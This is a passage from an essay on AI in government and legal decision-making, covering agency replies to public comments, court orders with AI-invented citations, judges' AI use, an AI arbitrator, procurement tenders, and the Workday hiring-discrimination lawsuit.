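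Prompts would be particularly revealing. Aida compares an instruction to "respond to each comment" with one to "rebut and reject all critical comments". Both could produce polite, detailed replies, and a reader of the final rule might not be able to tell which the agency had used. A manager can also give a human employee the second instruction, but the employee may develop doubts while working on the reply and raise them.

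Officials can lose the right to decide a matter if they have an "unalterably closed mind" about it. Ascher and Lewis know of no challenger who has met that standard, since officials can nearly always claim that they might have been persuaded. A prompt that forbids the AI to concede anything would be much clearer evidence of a closed mind, at least if officials adopted the AI's replies without further thought.

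Agencies may resist releasing prompts. The SweetREX slides mention more than 8,000 words of prompts but don't reproduce them. The slide that mentions them is marked for the exemption in US records law that protects internal deliberations, even though the prompts instruct a tool that may have replaced part of the deliberation.

Disclosing the prompts would still not show whether anyone had read the comments. An agency could also disclose how many comments staff opened, how it chose them, and how often staff changed the AI's grouping or reply. This information would be easy to collect and would give a court or a journalist something specific to ask about. Officials could inflate the count by opening comments without reading them, but that would create a false record, which is riskier than disclosing nothing.

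### Writing the reply

Aida's strongest argument is that an official who has to defend a rule in writing against a good objection may find that she can't. Aida compares this to teaching, where teachers often discover gaps in their own understanding when they explain an idea. If AI writes even the first draft, the official may never find out that she can't defend the rule.

Critics of notice and comment reply that agencies have usually made up their minds by the time comments arrive. They have spent months or years on the proposal and are reluctant to abandon it, whoever drafts the answers. Officials did not read every mass comment before AI, either. According to Government Executive, law professor Cary Coglianese told a panel that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces into categories. Officials who get a summary from software instead of a contractor are not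 reading much less than they did before.

Both objections have some force, but neither removes the case for human drafting. Agencies do sometimes change rules after comments, and Spangher and colleagues found commenters' own wording in some of the changes. The contractors with scissors also had to read the comments, and one of them could have told an official about a surprising letter. Most importantly, sorting comments and answering them are separate tasks, so an agency can automate the sorting and still have people write the answers.

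Nobody seems to have tested Aida's claim on officials. A department could test it by giving two teams the same objections, asking one to write replies and the other to edit AI drafts, and comparing how often each recommended a change to the rule. The objections should include some that independent experts consider correct, since changing more rules is not an improvement in itself.

Human drafting would be slow but feasible. If 100,000 comments contain 200 distinct arguments and each argument takes two hours to investigate and answer, the work takes 400 hours, or ten weeks for one official. That is far longer than SweetREX's 12 minutes but short compared with the years that agencies can spend on a major rule. Agencies could also use AI drafts for routine points.

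*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) suggests that agencies supervise AI as they supervise junior employees, with rigorous review and procedures that make sure the review happens. The comparison works well for research and sorting but less well for replies, because a junior employee who drafts a reply learns something about the rule and can warn her supervisor. With AI, the supervisor may be the first person to think about the objection. The supervisor has to open the test results if she writes the answer to the fire officer herself, but she can edit an AI's answer without opening them.

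## Case reports from the courts

A judge can sign an order without reading the cases it cites, just as an agency can answer a comment that no one there has read. Outsiders are more likely to catch the judge, because the order names the cases and the losing side has a reason to look them up.

### Two invented cases in a divorce order

In June 2025, the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a trial court's order because the order relied on two cases that do not exist. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, Judge Watkins (2025) explained how the citations got into the order.

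A husband filed for divorce in April 2022. His wife said she had moved to Texas by then, and he notified her by publication, which usually means a notice in a newspaper. The court granted the divorce that July. In October 2023 the wife asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her. The husband's lawyer filed a response citing seven cases that do not appear to exist.

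The trial court held a hearing and ruled against the wife. Its order, which the husband's lawyer appears to have drafted, relied on two of the seven cases. American judges often ask the winning side to write a proposed order. This saves judges time and is normally harmless if they read the order carefully before signing.

The same lawyer seems to have written both the submission and the court's response. If she used AI for both, the exchange came close to an AI-to-AI loop, even though the court may have had no AI tools. But the judge held a hearing and may have reached a view there before signing.

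The wife's side told the appeal court about the two cases. The husband's lawyer did not answer the accusation, and her own brief cited 15 cases, of which seven were invented and four were real but did not relate to the points she cited them for. She used one of the invented cases to ask for her legal fees, which Georgia law does not allow for an appeal.

The appeal court cancelled the order and fined the lawyer $2,500, the maximum it could impose, payable to the wife. It also ordered a new hearing, which left her request to reopen the divorce undecided, as it had been 20 months earlier.

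She might have lost if the order had misdescribed two real cases instead of citing two invented ones. There was no transcript of the trial court's hearing, and without one, Georgia's appeal courts normally presume that the judge followed the law. The invented cases overcame that presumption because the defect was visible in the order itself.

The appeal court made no finding about "who (or what)" had put the invented cases into the order, because it decides questions of law and cannot hear new evidence. It also said it could only speculate that AI had written the lawyer's brief. The court thought the brief's 73% rate of bogus citations was consistent with the use of a general-purpose language model. It cited research in which older models gave wrong answers about a court's main ruling at least 75% of the time. The brief's seven plausible but non-existent cases are better evidence of AI use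 than the similar percentages, which prove little because misdescribing a real case is a different mistake from inventing one.

The opinion does not name the trial judge or explain why the judge signed the order.

### Drafts that skipped review

A month later, two federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers reported errors in them. Both later sent letters of explanation to the head of the courts' administrative office, who forwarded them to the Senate.

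Judge Neals of New Jersey had refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors against the drug company CorMedix. A law student interning in his office had used ChatGPT for legal research. Neals did not allow this, but he had told his staff so only verbally. An early draft of the decision then went onto the court's public docket without the usual review and citation checking (Neals, 2025).

The company's lawyers reported the errors 22 days later. According to a summary by Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, the opinion misstated the outcomes of cases and contained quotations that did not appear in the decisions it cited. It also attributed statements to the defendants that they said they had never made.

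Neals issued a corrected opinion in late August and again refused to dismiss the lawsuit, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. The errors may therefore have made no difference to the result, but the second opinion does not settle this, because a judge who has already announced a decision may be reluctant to reverse it.

In Mississippi, Judge Wingate temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and universities. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from information on the docket. Again, the court issued an early draft without the usual review (Wingate, 2025).

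The errors in this order were worse. Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, reports that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been part of the case, quoted phrases that are not in the state law, and cited sworn statements by four people who may not exist. The state's lawyers pointed out the problems within two days.

Wingate blamed "a lapse in human oversight", and Neals blamed human error. Neither judge said whether he had read the draft before it went out under his name. If Wingate had, the missing rounds of review would be only part of the problem, since someone familiar with the Mississippi case might have noticed 11 extra plaintiffs.

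Neals has since put his ban on AI in writing and strengthened his review process. The written ban might not have stopped the intern, who had also broken a strict law school policy. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft independently, and staff attach a printout of each cited case from Westlaw, a legal database. The printouts are a better safeguard because nobody can print a made-up case from Westlaw, and the judge can check the relevant page.

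### An error that survived the correction

Wingate's corrected order still cited a non-existent case. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, notes that the news site Mississippi Today had publicly questioned the citation in July 2025. Wingate did not mention it in his letter to the Senate three months later. His staff may have fixed the errors the state had listed but not checked everything else in the order.

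Both judges also removed their faulty rulings from public view, so that nobody would rely on them in later cases. Wingate refused the state's request to put the original back and called the mistakes "clerical". The appeal judges could examine the original only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion, and they called themselves "lucky" that it had. A court could prevent confusion just as well by leaving the order on the docket with "withdrawn" stamped across every page. People could then see what had gone wrong and whether the correction had fixed it.

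On 22 October 2026, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, cancelled the longer-lasting injunction that Wingate had issued after his first order and gave the case to another judge. The reasons included the invented material and the majority's view that Wingate had misread Supreme Court decisions. The court did not decide whether the state law is constitutional.

At the hearing, the lawyer for the teachers and students argued that AI had not told Wingate to block the law (Vance and Bose, 2026, *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*). One of the appeal judges asked whether the panel could be confident that the invented citations had not swayed Wingate (Law360, *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*). Probably no one can answer that question without a record of what he thought before he saw the draft.

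### What happens to lawyers and to judges

Similar mistakes can have serious consequences for lawyers. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over a lawyer's unpaid fees in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, lawyers on both sides filed AI-generated citations to nonexistent cases. On each side, an out-of-state lawyer used AI without checking the results, and a local lawyer did not review filings that carried their electronic signature.

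Judge Sharion Aycock called the case "a prime example of the risk associated with serving as a rubber-stamp", as quoted in 404 Media's *Judge Learns Lawyers on Both Sides of Case Used AI*. She cancelled the trial and later removed all four lawyers from the case. She also fined them a total of $8,000 and barred the two out-of-state lawyers from her district for two years, according to Mealey's *Judge Boots 4 Lawyers From Case After Both Sides Caught Misusing AI* (2026). The clients, who did nothing wrong as far as the order shows, had to find new lawyers.

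Other courts have gone further. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations and ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, suspended two immigration lawyers in June 2026, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. The penalties were milder in a case listed in a tracker kept by the law firm Ropes & Gray, where the judge imposed a $1,000 fine, required a course on AI and ordered payment of the other side's related costs. The judge refused to dismiss the lawsuit because that would have punished the client.

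Judges face much lighter consequences. The Fifth Circuit took one case away from Wingate but imposed no sanction on him, and Neals had to explain himself to a senator. Each judge said he had dealt with the junior employee who used AI.

Some of this difference is justified. Federal judges hold office for life, and Congress can remove them only by impeachment, which protects them from politicians who dislike their rulings. If judges could be fined or removed for a faulty order, people would have a reason to look for faults in unpopular decisions. But requiring judges to explain publicly how an invented case got into an order would pose little risk to their independence. Wingate initially told the parties that "[n]o further explanation is warranted". Grassley later told him that judges should meet a higher standard than lawyers because their rulings bind people.

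In Bovens's terms, the senator was a forum that could ask questions but had little power to impose consequences. The appeal court had more power, but it could use that power only because the state appealed.

### How judges use AI

Both judges' staff had used general-purpose tools, which are now common in federal courts. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 judges in the federal courts they studied for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), and 112 replied. Of those who replied, 61.6% had used at least one generative AI tool in their work, according to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026). About 22% used AI weekly or daily, and 38% never used it.

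With 112 replies, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, but the judges who didn't reply add more uncertainty. Of the 502 judges in the sample, 69 are known to have used AI. If none of the 390 who didn't reply had used it, the share would be 14%, and if all of them had, it would be 91%. Neither extreme is likely, but judges interested in AI may be more willing to answer questions about it.

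Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026) reports that legal research was the most common use of AI among judges and their staff. Legal research can mean anything from finding a statute to asking a chatbot which side should win, so the survey does not show how often AI shapes a decision.

A third of the judges allowed or encouraged their staff to use AI, 20% banned it and nearly 18% discouraged it, according to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*. Neals would have been among the judges who banned AI when his intern used ChatGPT, so a judge's answers may not match what happens in chambers. Judges also reported that use was growing faster than training, according to Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026).

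Heavy caseloads are the main argument for judges using AI. A two-year wait for a ruling harms a person even if the ruling is perfect. In the Ninth Circuit, people without lawyers filed 49% of last year's appeals, often in handwriting. The court uses AI to turn the handwriting into readable text, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), which retells a Reuters interview with the judge who leads the federal courts' AI task force. This saves staff time and may help a judge understand someone who would otherwise be at a disadvantage.

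When a handwritten appeal is transcribed, the judge still has to read the person's argument. Some courts are also working with legal software companies on tools that can summarise filings or prepare drafts for judges. These can replace some of that reading, so a judge who relies on them may never learn what the tools left out.

The fair comparison is with what judges did before AI. They relied on clerks' summaries and on orders drafted by the winning side, and nobody seems to have measured how often those were wrong. But a clerk who has spent a day with the file can answer questions about it and is likely to mention anything that seemed odd.

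### An AI arbitrator with human steps

In late 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a private organisation that helps settle disputes outside the courts, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone. Both sides have to agree to use it.

The AI reads the documents and summarises each side's claims, and the parties can correct its understanding of their case. It then assesses the claims and drafts a decision, called an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, can change it, and issues the final award.

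Asking the parties to check the summary helps because they are the most likely to notice an omission. Suppose a builder claims $40,000 for extra concrete and the summary leaves out the email in which the customer approved it. The builder will probably object at once, whereas an arbitrator reading a well-argued draft might never learn that the email exists. The people who responded to the water consultation had no similar chance to correct how Consult had classified their views.

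The arbitrator's review of the draft is harder to assess. An arbitrator who starts from the AI's conclusion may accept it, much as many of Wilson's participants accepted a biased shortlist. The association could test for this by giving some arbitrators the documents without the draft and comparing their awards with those of arbitrators who saw it.

If the builder's own AI wrote the claim and also approved the summary, the human arbitrator would be the only person to work through the dispute. Mistakes would also be harder to correct than in court, because arbitration is usually private and US courts rarely cancel an award for a legal error alone. But the parties choose this process, and for a small dispute a quick answer may matter more to them than a right of appeal.

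### Why courts catch errors, and when they don't

Opposing lawyers first reported the errors in the Georgia order and in both federal rulings. They had clients who stood to gain, could look up the cases in a database, and had the court's reasons in writing. The Georgia and Mississippi errors also reached an appeals court that could change the outcome. A rejected job applicant usually has none of these advantages.

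But these cases are known only because somebody noticed the errors, so they do not show how many go unnoticed. No official count exists. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley that it does not systematically track court action over AI use in filings. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of decisions that deal with AI-invented material, and it has grown past 1,000 entries. The database covers several countries and can include only cases where a court discovered the problem and wrote about it. A rising count could mean that lawyers are making more mistakes, that courts are checking more carefully, or both.

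The *Withers* case shows that having lawyers on both sides is not always enough to catch false citations. The judge found them herself when she could not locate the cases. Each side had a professional reason to check the other's brief, but lawyers who don't check their own citations may not check their opponent's either.

Some people have no lawyer to check the other side's filings. Suppose a landlord's lawyer uses AI to draft an eviction claim and a proposed order, and the order cites an invented case saying that a text message counts as proper notice. The tenant does not come to court, perhaps because she never saw the papers, and the judge signs the order along with 60 others that morning. Nobody has a reason to look up the case. Even if the tenant later learns that it was invented, she may already have moved out and be unable to afford an appeal.

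The Georgia divorce began similarly, with the wife taking no known part until after the court had granted it. If she had not gone back to court, perhaps nobody would have looked closely at how her husband's lawyer cited cases.

Subtle errors are also more likely to go uncorrected. An opponent can prove in a few minutes that a case doesn't exist, but may need several hours to show that a real case has been quoted out of context. The judge then has to decide which reading is right. These errors are less likely to be counted as AI mistakes, because lawyers have long disagreed about how to read cases, and a strained reading of a real case looks like ordinary advocacy.

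### What a signature is worth

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, lawyers who sign a filing already certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and law. In *Withers*, the two local lawyers signed filings they had not read, so the requirement did not keep the invented cases out, though it gave the judge someone to question and punish afterwards.

Punishment should encourage other lawyers to check their citations, but perhaps not enough. Suppose checking 15 citations takes two and a half hours and a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, so the check costs $750. If the only penalty is a $2,500 fine, a lawyer who cared only about money would skip the check whenever the chance of being fined for the brief was below 30%. Losing a case or the right to practise costs far more, so those penalties should deter careless lawyers better than a small fine.

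Some people keep filing invented citations after being caught. According to the *Withers* order, one of the out-of-state lawyers apologised for hers at a hearing, then filed more in a bankruptcy case two months later.

### Checking citations before they reach the docket

A computer can check whether a cited case exists before anyone relies on it. The federal appeals courts for the Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits already use AI to check tens of thousands of filings against their procedural and technical rules. They could also add a search for each cited case, which doesn't require AI.

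Courts could run the same search on their own orders. Neals and Wingate both had citation-checking software, but their staff put the drafts on the docket without using it. Staff could not forget the check if the docketing system blocked any order with an unrecognised citation until someone had checked the citation. Such a block would probably have stopped the Georgia order and the non-existent case in Wingate's correction. It would not have caught Wingate's 11 extra plaintiffs, but software could also compare an order's parties with the list on the docket.

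Such a search would have caught the seven invented cases in the husband's brief in the Georgia appeal, but missed the four real ones that did not support the argument. It would also have needed to compare case names, because one invented case, *Miller v. Miller*, had a page reference that matched a real criminal case involving a different Miller. A program that looked up only the reference might have accepted it.

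AI can help check whether a real case supports a claim, but Liu and colleagues found that it raises many false alarms. It is more reliable to require lawyers to link to the exact passage, which the judge can read in a minute. The lawyer would also have to find that passage, which is hard to do without opening the case.

### Disclosure, questions and a first opinion

Some judges order lawyers to disclose whether they used AI. Disclosure can help a judge identify which filings need a closer look, but not if almost every lawyer has to answer yes. That could happen because, as Neals pointed out, common research tools now have AI built in.

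Disclosure also depends on people knowing that AI was used and admitting it. The local lawyers in *Withers* did not know their colleagues had used AI, and Neals's intern did not tell him. Pemberton (2026), in *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology*, reports that three judges discussed the shortcomings of disclosure rules at an event run by Everlaw, which sells AI software to lawyers. He presents practical safeguards within chambers as better than blanket bans.

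Questioning a lawyer in person reveals more. A judge can ask what happened in the cited case and why it resembles the current one. AI could help the lawyer rehearse, but a lawyer who can answer unexpected questions has had to think about the case. The main drawback is that questioning takes time. Judges decide many motions on paper, so they could save such questions for the cited cases that matter most to the result.

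None of this checks the judge's own thinking. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas who helped write the survey of judges, says he does his own preparation and uses AI as an extra check. A judge who works this way can notice when an AI draft differs from her own view and go back to the filings to see why. If she starts with the draft, she has no view of her own to compare it with. The experiment with tumour samples suggests that people who commit to a view first seldom abandon it, although this means they can also miss good corrections.

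Even two or three sentences written before the judge opens the draft would help. If the draft contained invented cases, she could compare her decision with the note to see whether the draft had changed her mind. The Fifth Circuit had no such evidence about Wingate. Judges would probably want to keep these notes private, as they do other notes about pending cases, but could still use them to check their own work.

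### The stalled effort to write rules

The US federal courts have given their judges advice on AI but few binding rules. Their interim guidance of July 2025 warns against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. It recommends that judges and staff independently verify everything AI produces, and reminds them that they are accountable for work done with AI. It leaves them to consider whether to disclose their use of it.

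The judiciary has not published the guidance, and the public knows its contents mainly from the Administrative Office's letter to Grassley. A litigant who suspects that AI wrote an order therefore cannot easily find out what the judge was supposed to do. Grassley later urged the courts to adopt formal measures, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*. The task force has made 30 recommendations and identified more than 60 issues to examine. Its chairman said in September 2026 that further guidance could come within a year.

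Formal rulemaking has moved more slowly. The courts' best-known proposal, Rule 707, deals with machine-generated evidence that a party presents without an expert witness. It would not cover invented citations in briefs or AI drafts of court orders. The public could comment on it until February 2026. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes the wider effort to write AI rules as close to being shelved because of worries about the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI.

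Courts could avoid the problem of definition with a rule about citations. Before a brief or an order goes onto the docket, someone would have to confirm that every cited case exists and supports the point it is cited for, whoever or whatever wrote the document. Lawyers already have much of this duty under Rule 11, so the main change would be for judges. The rule would also protect people whose opponents never appear, if the court's own staff did the checking.

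## Case reports from procurement and hiring: who can challenge the result

Losing bidders can challenge the result of a public tender in some of the ways opposing lawyers challenge each other in court, because they know the market and can usually make the buyer explain its decision. Rejected job applicants mostly can't, even though an employer may score as many written applications as a public buyer scores bids.

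Suppose a city receives 40 bids to clean its schools, and a private company receives 40 applications for a manager's job. Both score them with AI, and the software misreads one document in each pile. It gives a cleaning firm no marks for staff training because the training plan is in an appendix. It also misses an applicant's ten years of experience because her CV has an unusual layout.

| | Losing bidder | Rejected applicant |
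|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the decision | Usually entitled to them | Usually gets a standard email |
| Information about the winner | Usually the name and some comparison | Almost none |
| Time to object before the result is final | Often, because the buyer must wait before signing | None |
| Who can review the decision | A tribunal, an audit body or a court | A court or regulator, mainly for discrimination or data protection |

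In the EU, a buyer generally has to send losing bidders a summary of its reasons and then wait at least ten days before signing. In the United States, a bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which has 100 days to decide. The cleaning firm would see the zero for training and object, knowing it had sent a training plan. The applicant would not learn that the software had missed her experience, and even if she did, misreading a CV is not in itself discrimination.

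### AI in writing and scoring bids

Few governments are known to use AI to score bids. Open Contracting Partnership's *AI in public procurement* lists 37 government uses of AI in purchasing, and most organise data, draft documents, answer questions or look for fraud. In Brazil, for example, the ALICE system checked nearly 191,000 purchasing processes in 2023 and alerted auditors to possible problems.

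Only a few entries describe systems that come close to choosing a supplier. South Africa's National Treasury has algorithms that score suppliers partly on socioeconomic criteria, and Finland's central purchasing agency has run pilots on analysing tender documents and processing requests to participate. The list gives no error rates for either. The organisation, a non-profit that works on public purchasing, gathered the examples from its own staff and contacts, so the list would probably miss an official who pastes bids into a chatbot for a summary.

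AI can also shape the result before anyone bids. Tempe, a city in Arizona, has piloted a tool that drafts the description of the work, the evaluation criteria and the questions for bidders. If bidders then use AI to answer, even officials who score every bid themselves will be comparing AI-written answers with AI-written criteria. Careful officials could still choose badly if the criteria left out something important, such as whether a cleaning contractor can work at night.

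Much of the information about how bidders use AI comes from companies that sell it. In *ChatGPT instead of an expert?*, von Rauch of Forgent AI, which sells software to bidders, reports that more and more bid teams use AI. She writes that specialised tools find the relevant passages with nearly 100% accuracy, compared with 50–70% for general tools such as ChatGPT, but she does not describe a test that produced these figures.

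Forgent also advertises that one customer's win rate rose by 78%. A firm can achieve that without writing better bids if it stops entering tenders it would have lost. For example, a firm that wins 16 of 80 tenders has a win rate of 20%. If it skips 35 of the tenders it would have lost, it wins 16 of 45, and its win rate rises by 78%, to about 36%.

None of this evidence shows a bid that AI both wrote and scored. Such bids may exist unreported, since neither bidders nor buyers have much reason to disclose them.

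### Asking bidders whether they used AI

The UK government published a policy note on AI in procurement in March 2024 and reissued it in February 2025 as PPN 017, to fit a new procurement law. The note does not ban AI-written bids. It suggests questions buyers can ask bidders about whether AI helped write their tender, but the answers cannot affect the score. It also suggests further checks on whether a bidder can do the work, such as site visits and presentations.

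The note separately covers suppliers that will use AI to deliver the service. In *Did you use AI to write this tender?*, Sanchez-Graells, who studies procurement law, wrote that the original version's warning about AI in delivery was potentially helpful, but that the way it handled the issue was wrong and potentially very problematic.

Evaluators who read the answer to an unscored question may find it hard to ignore. In the cover-letter experiments described earlier, recruiters valued human writing more once they knew that applicants were using AI. A buyer could avoid this problem by withholding the answers from evaluators until they have finished scoring.

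The answers will also become less useful as more bidders say yes. If a firm promises 12 trained cleaners at each school by September, whether it employs the cleaners matters much more than whether AI wrote the sentence. A buyer would learn more by asking who at the firm checked the promise and then calling that person.

### Bidders who relied on AI

A right to challenge a tender is useful only to a bidder that notices the problem in time. In the Lower Saxony case that von Rauch describes, a company bidding to supply a public buyer with chatbots and voice bots had ChatGPT 4.5 review the tender documents and did not consult an expert. ChatGPT found nothing wrong. After losing, the company discovered that the buyer had not stated the maximum quantity it could order under the agreement, although EU case law requires buyers to do so.

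The company took the matter to the Lower Saxony procurement tribunal, which in April 2025 rejected the main complaints as inadmissible because bidders must raise any error they could have recognised before the bid deadline. The company argued that it had understood the problem only after getting legal advice. In von Rauch's translation, the tribunal replied that if a company uses a language model instead of a lawyer, "errors made by that model are attributable to the company".

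The deadline stops bidders from keeping quiet about an error they have spotted and complaining only if they lose. But in this case the buyer's mistake also went uncorrected, because ChatGPT, the only reader on the company's side, missed it. Under the ruling, the company could not pass the blame to ChatGPT and was in the same position as if a careless employee had read the documents.

This company used AI to read a tender, whereas some American firms seem to have used it to write their complaints. A firm can protest to GAO without a lawyer, and in 2025 several protests cited GAO decisions that do not exist. In May, in *Raven Investigations & Security Consulting*, GAO warned that it could punish firms for citing such decisions. In September it dismissed a protest by Oready, which had cited non-existent decisions in more than one case.

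GAO is well placed to catch these citations because it can search its own decisions. But dismissing a protest is a severe penalty, since the underlying complaint may be sound. For example, even if the cleaning firm cited an invented decision, its training plan would still be in the appendix. GAO can reduce the risk of rejecting sound complaints by letting a firm correct its first such filing and dismissing protests only from repeat offenders.

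### Who is responsible for a screening tool

Derek Mobley says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 through software made by the American company Workday, and that every employer turned him down. He is Black, over 40, and has anxiety and depression. He says he sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. He also says he was rejected for another job that had the same requirements as the work he was already doing as a contractor for the employer offering it.

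In 2023 Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it only sells software and that the federal discrimination laws do not cover it. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The laws apply to employers' agents as well as to employers. Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional part of hiring to it, such as rejecting candidates, whether a person or a program does the work.

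She contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40. The company that made the spreadsheet would not be responsible, because its program took no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly do take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

At the hearing, Lin asked about a vendor that secretly designs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless the employer knew about the design. If the law did not cover vendors either, nobody would be liable for that discrimination. Lin thought Congress had closed this gap by including agents in the definition of an employer.

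She did dismiss the claims that Workday acted as an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself, and that it discriminated intentionally, because he had not alleged facts showing intent. The main remaining claims were for disparate impact, which means that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage even if nobody intends it.

### The collective and the 1.1 billion applications

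In May 2025, Lin provisionally let other people aged 40 and over join the age claim. The standard at that stage is low, and the only immediate effect was that applicants could receive a notice inviting them to join. But the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) also addresses whether software can be part of a decision that a person completes, which matters to every employer with a similar tool.

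Workday argued that its software does not recommend anyone. Its Candidate Skills Match tool compares the skills in an application with those in the job advertisement and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin was willing to assume that the software could not reject anyone without the employer. An applicant could still qualify for the group if the employer received a "low" rating for them, and Workday would remain in the case even if a recruiter made the final decision.

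Applicants who alleged that they had to compete on unequal terms could seek an order changing the practice without showing that they would have got the job. Claims for money may require them to show more.

Workday objected that the group would be enormous, because employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software since September 2020. That figure overstates how many people AI turned down, because many people send dozens of applications, and it includes rejections by recruiters who read the application and by employers who had switched the AI features off. Workday had a reason to give a large number, since it was arguing that there were too many people to notify. Lin called the figure a "rough estimate" that ignored the limits on who could join. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

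On 22 June 2026, Lin ruled that the applicants could also use California's discrimination law, even if they lived and applied for jobs elsewhere, because Workday allegedly did the screening from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday can be liable under this law for its own part in screening. The applicants therefore don't first have to prove that each employer was liable.

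Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Lin also kept a claim that the software treats signs such as employment gaps as evidence of illness or disability. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the procedure for adding it. Law360 reports that in July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal the question of whether job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law.

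### How vendor and employer can point to each other

Workday says that employers make the decisions. It told Reuters, in a report that Claims Journal republished, that its tools make no hiring decisions and look only at qualifications. On 10 November 2026 it asked Lin to break up the age group and not let the other claims proceed as class actions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings, in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

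Workday reasonably points out that the more than 11,500 organisations using its software each choose which features to switch on. Among the employers named in the plaintiffs' declarations, 112 had enabled one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not, so fewer than one in five could have used those features to screen applicants. Workday adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both groups of employers.

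But similar rejection emails do not show that the features are fair. Suppose 20% of younger applicants and 19% of older ones get interviews at employers without the features, compared with 20% and 14% at employers with them. If the jobs and applicants were otherwise alike, the features would be holding older people back, even though everyone rejected would have received the same email. Detecting this requires comparing applicants by age, which Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not do because the data contained no ages.

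The plaintiffs have had trouble getting better evidence. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) describes a ruling of 29 May 2026 in which another judge of the same court held that Workday did not have to hand over its bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday can therefore tell the public that it tests its tools for bias without showing the results to people who say the tools harmed them.

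The plaintiffs also asked Workday for its customers' data on applicants, but the judge found they had not shown that Workday controlled it. They had also demanded the same data from third parties, some of whom told them to ask Workday. The judge encouraged everyone to work the problem out together.

A rejected applicant could face the same difficulty even if she doesn't sue. The employer might truthfully tell her that its recruiter relied on the software's ratings and can't explain them, and the vendor might truthfully reply that the employer chose to read only the applications rated "strong". Neither would have accounted for the decision in Bovens's sense. When buying the software, an employer could prevent this by requiring the vendor to share its test results and to record each rating and which applications the recruiter opened.

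The case has also been slow for reasons unrelated to AI. A week before a deadline in January 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for six more months, blaming late or incomplete documents from Workday. The US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) responded that the lawyers' conduct raised serious questions about whether they could represent so many people.

Applicants have less federal help than in 2024, when the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, supported Mobley. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the commission and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcing civil rights laws. Private lawsuits like Mobley's therefore matter more, and his has gone nearly four years without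 a finding on whether the software discriminates.

### Does approving a ranked list count as deciding?

Suppose software ranks 300 applicants for a job. A recruiter reads the top 30 applications, picks eight people to interview and clicks "approve", which sends everyone else a rejection. She clearly decided whether to interview the applicant in 20th place, but it is less clear who rejected the one in 200th place, whose application she never opened.

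Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. The regulation's preamble lists online recruitment without human intervention as an example of what the right covers.

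In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an employer to argue that a recruiter's click made a decision human. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that produces credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the lender might have been unable to explain the score to the borrower, and SCHUFA would not have counted as having made a decision.

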